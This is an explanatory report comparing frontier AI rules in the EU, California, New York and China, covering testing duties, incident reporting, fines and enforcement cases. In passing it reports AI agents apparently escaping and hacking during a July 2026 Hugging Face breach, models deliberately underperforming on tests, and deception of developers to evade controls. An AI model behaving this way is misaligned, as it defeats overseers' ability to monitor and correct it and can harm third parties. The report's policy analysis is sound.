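- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
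- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The article doesn't list the tests, set a limit on acceptable risk or mention outside evaluators. A company could run a few easy tests and argue that it had complied. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice.

### The steps in the code of practice

The code's Safety and Security chapter begins with a framework much like those that companies already publish, and OpenAI has adapted its own to comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four, the company defines measurable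 tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

Under the code, each company defines its own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example. A model reaches METR's sample cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the company would check the identity of anyone seeking its advanced cyber abilities. METR offers these only as examples and warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient. Claude Mythos Preview's results in UK AISI's simulated corporate attack already put it well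 past the eight-hour mark, so a developer with a similar model would need a higher tier.

Under the code, developers run lighter tests at set points during training and a full assessment before release. The full assessment must use elicitation at least as good as a realistic attacker's and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time, so a shorter test, such as the one Anthropic allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't automatically break the code.

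The company may then go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold or withdraw it if necessary. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which commits it to a delay in only two situations that depend on its rivals. The code makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company writes its own definition of "acceptable" and could try to include its competitors' behaviour in that definition, though it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

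### What the AI Office receives and when

The company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least a week before the model's release.

The company reports its test results in a Model Report, where it explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it tested the model and what would change that judgment. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can look at some of the raw evidence. The report is due by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late, or three weeks after release, if it first provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

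Companies must update the report every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines their case for safety. They can redact it only where national security law requires. This exception could apply to American companies whose models go through the NSA's classified benchmark, since they may be unable to share the results with the EU.

The public is entitled to much less. Companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

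### When outsiders must test the model

The code requires both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators to test the model. Evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the company financially or operationally and the company doesn't control their conclusions.

There are two exceptions to the outside testing requirement. One lets a company skip the testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already met the code's conditions for use as a reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception is reasonable for a small update and should rarely help a company launching a more powerful model.

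The other exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception could matter a lot because there are few qualified evaluators. A company might also make the exception more likely to apply by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept.

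The rules on external testing changed during drafting. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester before release. The final version of the chapter relies on independent evaluators instead. The research group interface had wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no suitable evaluator. The final text is close to this but also exempts similarly safe models.

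The code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. This access must include the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

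A company must send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

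### Who signed and what signing means

The Commission's experts wrote the code over nine months and several drafts, using comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. Companies therefore influenced the code and can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with the AI Act either way.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and no Chinese developer is on the list.

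Mistral and IBM signed the code, even though neither had published the framework for severe risks that it promised at Seoul. If either develops a model with systemic risk, it will have to give the AI Office such a framework, but the public might still not see it.

A company that doesn't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta has to do this for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright. A non-signatory might persuade the Commission that a different kind of test is adequate, but it has to make the whole case itself, whereas signatories can follow a method that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have already accepted.

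A company that signs and follows the code can still be penalised, because following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself either. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation without a valid excuse, the Commission could fine it only by establishing a breach of the Act, such as a failure to use state-of-the-art methods. The skipped evaluation would be useful evidence, and the Commission must take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine. The code is also partly a stopgap until formal European technical standards exist. Companies that follow those standards will get a legal presumption of compliance, which the code doesn't provide.

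### The powers that began in August 2026

The Commission usually begins enforcement by using its power under Article 91 to demand documents and other information from a developer. If the response is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first showing that the company broke a rule.

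Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine, whereas METR has employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

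The same regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the requirement affects METR, which works for the Commission as well as with Anthropic and OpenAI.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask for specific safeguards. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A recall would have little effect on copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

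If there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the implementing regulation lets the Commission step in before launch and order a company to keep a model off the market while it investigates. This emergency power is the nearest thing in the European rules to a veto over a release, but developers can launch without permission unless the Commission intervenes. A company might challenge the power in court, because the articles the regulation relies on authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines but don't mention emergency bans.

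Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

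The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, a package of amendments to the Act, left the testing duties, the 10²⁵ threshold and these fines in place. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these rules will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus also added an article that lets the AI Office visit a company's premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

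### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

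Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq expects evaluations to follow but reports no fines and no use of the power to test, restrict or withdraw a model.

On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. The talks may fix problems faster than a legal case would, particularly while the science of testing is unsettled. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or whether a company agreed.

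Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The duty to report serious incidents was already in force, and the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If Benifei is right, the reporting system didn't give the EU the early warning it was meant to provide. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, since it may have published the post before a report was due. The Commission couldn't yet have fined it in any case.

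### Complaints that the rules are too heavy or too weak

When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, its head of global affairs argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act's wording partly supports him, because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or free access for researchers. The best reply is that "state of the art" testing needs a practical definition, and that a company with a better method can still use it. The code also lets smaller companies provide less detailed reports and requires less work for similarly safe models. The burden would be harder to defend if hundreds of models exceeded the compute threshold.

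Other critics worry that a company defines its own risk tiers, grades its own tests and may send the full results after launch. Unlike under a voluntary framework, however, the company has to explain its reasoning to an authority that can demand more evidence and run its own tests. This helps only if the authority has enough skilled staff. The code's drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They pointed to UK AISI, which had recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster, though it had no law to enforce.

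The Commission has since added outside expertise. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts will support the office. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of problems that a company leaves out of its report.

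Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The extra time matters less for frontier testing because newer models have overtaken most of these older ones.

Politics may limit enforcement more than the legal text does. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Before the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

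## The California and New York laws

California and New York have passed laws for frontier developers, but unlike the European AI Act, neither law requires companies to run state-of-the-art tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now copies most of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

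### Who has to comply in California

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so later training can push a model over the threshold. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

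Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

The compute threshold may leave a big gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it, and if the company counted training compute as the statute does, SB 53 didn't require it to publish its risk assessments for those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

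The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
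- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already publicly available in much the same form doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company, not the state, sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. The attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow its framework.

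SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, since specific ones are easier to break. Suppose one company promises to give an outside laboratory ten working days with each new model, while a rival promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both allow only four days, only the first has broken the law. The rival could probably skip outside testing altogether, as long as it had considered it. Stelling and colleagues had found that many companies' commitments were already vague.

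A company can also change its promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It published the new policy and its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires.

The law is still stronger than a voluntary commitment. A company has to follow whichever version of its framework is in force, and it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

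### What companies must report

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

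This deadline fills a gap in the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. Both releases would probably break the law now if the models exceeded the compute threshold. Google called its release experimental, and SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a service for paying subscribers.

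Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries.

California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

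The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It's therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

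SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated the law, the developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

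The provision doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so it wouldn't cover what the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had told METR. It might cover Tomek Korbak's internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents, if he met the other conditions.

Each violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the European Act allows fines of up to 3%. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost much more than $1 million.

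### What New York passed and then removed

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to hold back any frontier model whose release posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask to see the developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions and could seek a court order as well as a fine.

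Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains none of those provisions.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
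| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
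| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | No |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 under its own terms (90 days after signing), but amended on 27 March | 1 January 2027 |

The ban on unreasonably risky releases was the closest either state came to a pass mark for frontier models. It set no score, so a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, perhaps after the model was in use. But a developer couldn't have avoided the ban by writing a weak framework.

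An earlier print of New York's bill included an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections, but lawmakers removed both before passing it. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, instead lists them among the provisions that the later amendments removed.

The new revenue test exempts a well-funded start-up that spends heavily on training but sells little. The first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amendments removed them. Distillation can produce a capable model with much less compute, so this change adds to the problem with the 10²⁶ threshold.

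Some amendments broadened the RAISE Act. The original defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, while the new version adopts California's lower figure of more than 50 people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amendments also removed limits on when harm counted. When someone else caused the harm, the original required the developer's activities to be a "substantial factor" in it and the harm to be a foreseeable, probable consequence of them.

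New York will also supervise companies more closely than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs and, at least every two years, file a statement that identifies their major owners. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without filing can be fined $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules and consider new reporting requirements without new legislation. It could use these powers to ask for more information about tests, but the law doesn't clearly let it set a pass mark.

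Hochul justified the changes by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that large technology firms had spent millions lobbying against it. He had a reason to present the result as a victory over powerful opponents, and his statement doesn't prove which changes the lobbying produced. But a concern about vague wording would explain new definitions better than a 90% cut to the maximum fine.

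### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required for a model with that rating. These safeguards were meant to protect against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities.

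OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies.

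The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI could have revised the framework before the release instead of explaining it in the system card.

A court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote itself and decide whether proxy tests were good enough when the framework didn't specify a measure. OpenAI could argue that its reading was reasonable. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and public reporting shows no announced action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

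### California's case over the Hugging Face breach

The July breach led to a much larger case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

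On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and said OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and says the breach was one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified.

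Press accounts of the complaint describe claims for public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They don't mention SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments.

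The older laws suit this case in some ways. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, missed a required report or misled the public, and he could recover only a penalty. With a nuisance claim, he could argue that the testing itself was unsafe, whatever OpenAI had promised, and ask a judge to order the company to change it. That order could matter more to OpenAI than the fines, since 400 violations at $2,500 each would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

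### Voluntary audits for the labs

A 2025 version of SB 53 from a California State Assembly committee would have required frontier developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't include it.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor called an independent verification organisation.

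Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Frontier developers can still assess themselves, despite that headline. SB 813 gives them a modest incentive to get an independent audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under that law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

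California did require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots in SB 1119, signed on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Newsom went further in an executive order on 18 September. He asked state officials and outside experts to study placing approved auditors inside frontier labs, having them verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. He also asked them to consider extending incident reporting to loss-of-control events, which would address the uncertainty over breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Bonta sued OpenAI. The state doesn't appear to have published them by early December.

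Newsom left open the possibility of a special legislative session on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. He leaves office in January, so his successor may have to decide what to do with the recommendations.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to act, Cooley reports.

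As far as public reporting shows, neither Congress nor a court had overridden California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act by early December 2026, so developers still have to follow SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act, though the federal government may replace both.

The dispute is partly about whether federal rules should add to state laws or replace them. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, and Newsom has also called for strong national rules. Both state laws already allow regulators to let developers report incidents under a federal system instead, if its standards are at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports.

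If Congress overrode the two laws without replacing them, a company could again ignore its own framework unless doing so broke another law, such as the general rules against misleading the public. Bonta's lawsuit might survive, because nuisance and unfair-competition law apply to all businesses. Congress would have to word an override broadly to block those claims.

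## China's compulsory assessment before release

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public must first assess the product's safety, file the results with the internet regulator and, in practice, wait until the regulator is satisfied. This is the nearest existing case of a compulsory check before release. In California, New York and the European Union, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. China's check mainly concerns prohibited content and has little to do with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

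### From self-assessment to filing

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers all typical chatbots and image generators open to the public.

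The text reads like a registration rule. It borrows its filing procedure from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after they launched. Regulators have made it much stricter for generative AI, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through these steps:

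1. The company registers its algorithm under the older system, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and writes a self-assessment report. It also prepares its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It submits these documents and gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for testing the model before launch.
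4. If officials dislike the results, the company trains the model further and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to the national office. Some thought the CAC had hired outside testers. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, so a company that files now may face a different one.

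Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's finding, at least for products aimed at the public. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply, but it may have to keep doing so for a long time.

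By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Another 955 applications that call a model someone else has already filed had completed a simpler registration with local regulators. The national total rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Officials accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, and at that pace they probably can't examine each one in much depth. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up.

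A live application must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so users can check whether it has been filed or registered. Regulators can keep a service offline until they accept its filing. Services that break the Interim Measures face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

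The CAC publishes successful filings but not unsuccessful ones, so outsiders can't tell how many models it has held back. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing. The CAC hadn't necessarily rejected the rest, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to launch them.

### The test rules

Companies test their models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting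 subversion, promoting separatism or spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of others, such as privacy. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% pass |
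| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses any question that touches on politics. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The answers must also be acceptable, so a company has to teach its model what it may and may not say about these subjects. Companies must update all three question banks at least once a month.

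The standard applies its 90% pass rate to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so the rate is less lax than it may seem for a government that censors so heavily. A model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, but companies must also screen what users type and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Before training, they must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

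The main question bank shows that the authorities care most about core values and discrimination. It must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in these two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The two groups therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 compulsory questions, or 75%. The questions that a model must refuse need to cover only these two groups. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) likewise concludes that China's standards for generative AI reflect leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

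The standard is recommended, so it isn't legally binding by itself, but companies have good reason to follow it because they must give regulators much of the material it describes. Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, which examined the 2024 draft, found that companies could hire an outside tester but almost all ran the tests themselves. An anonymous technology worker quoted there thought companies could hide unsuitable training data from regulators.

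The officials' own tests provide some protection against this, and provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase benefits if customers think filing is difficult, but Bit Wise's lawyers also described repeated rounds of testing.

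### What the tests miss

GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, help a novice make a biological weapon or evade human control. A request for weapon instructions could fall under the risks on terrorism or national security, and answering it would probably lower the model's score. But the score doesn't show what the model can do, because a refusal counts as a pass and the standard doesn't require testing a version with fewer safeguards, which the British and American institutes often test.

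The sections on cybersecurity mostly cover protecting the service. Companies must look for vulnerabilities in their code, check the model for hidden backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs. These checks don't measure how well the model can attack someone else's systems.

An earlier version mentioned these dangers. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document the standard is based on, told companies to pay close attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and that people might use it to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no method of testing for any of these risks. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this instruction.

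Bit Wise also points out that the draft relied on simple questions and answers and didn't require testers to attempt jailbreaks. The final version's test methods don't require this either. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed that a capable model can still be easy to jailbreak. A service offered to the public in China would have filters on top of the model, though, and a separate Chinese standard covers adversarial attacks on machine learning. Officials may test for more than the published standard requires, but the lawyers all expected them to focus mainly on content.

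### Open weights, internal use and foreign launches

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023), limits them to services for the public within mainland China. The article also excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A lab could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing. It could also launch abroad first, as Bit Wise suggests some companies might do while they wait for approval at home.

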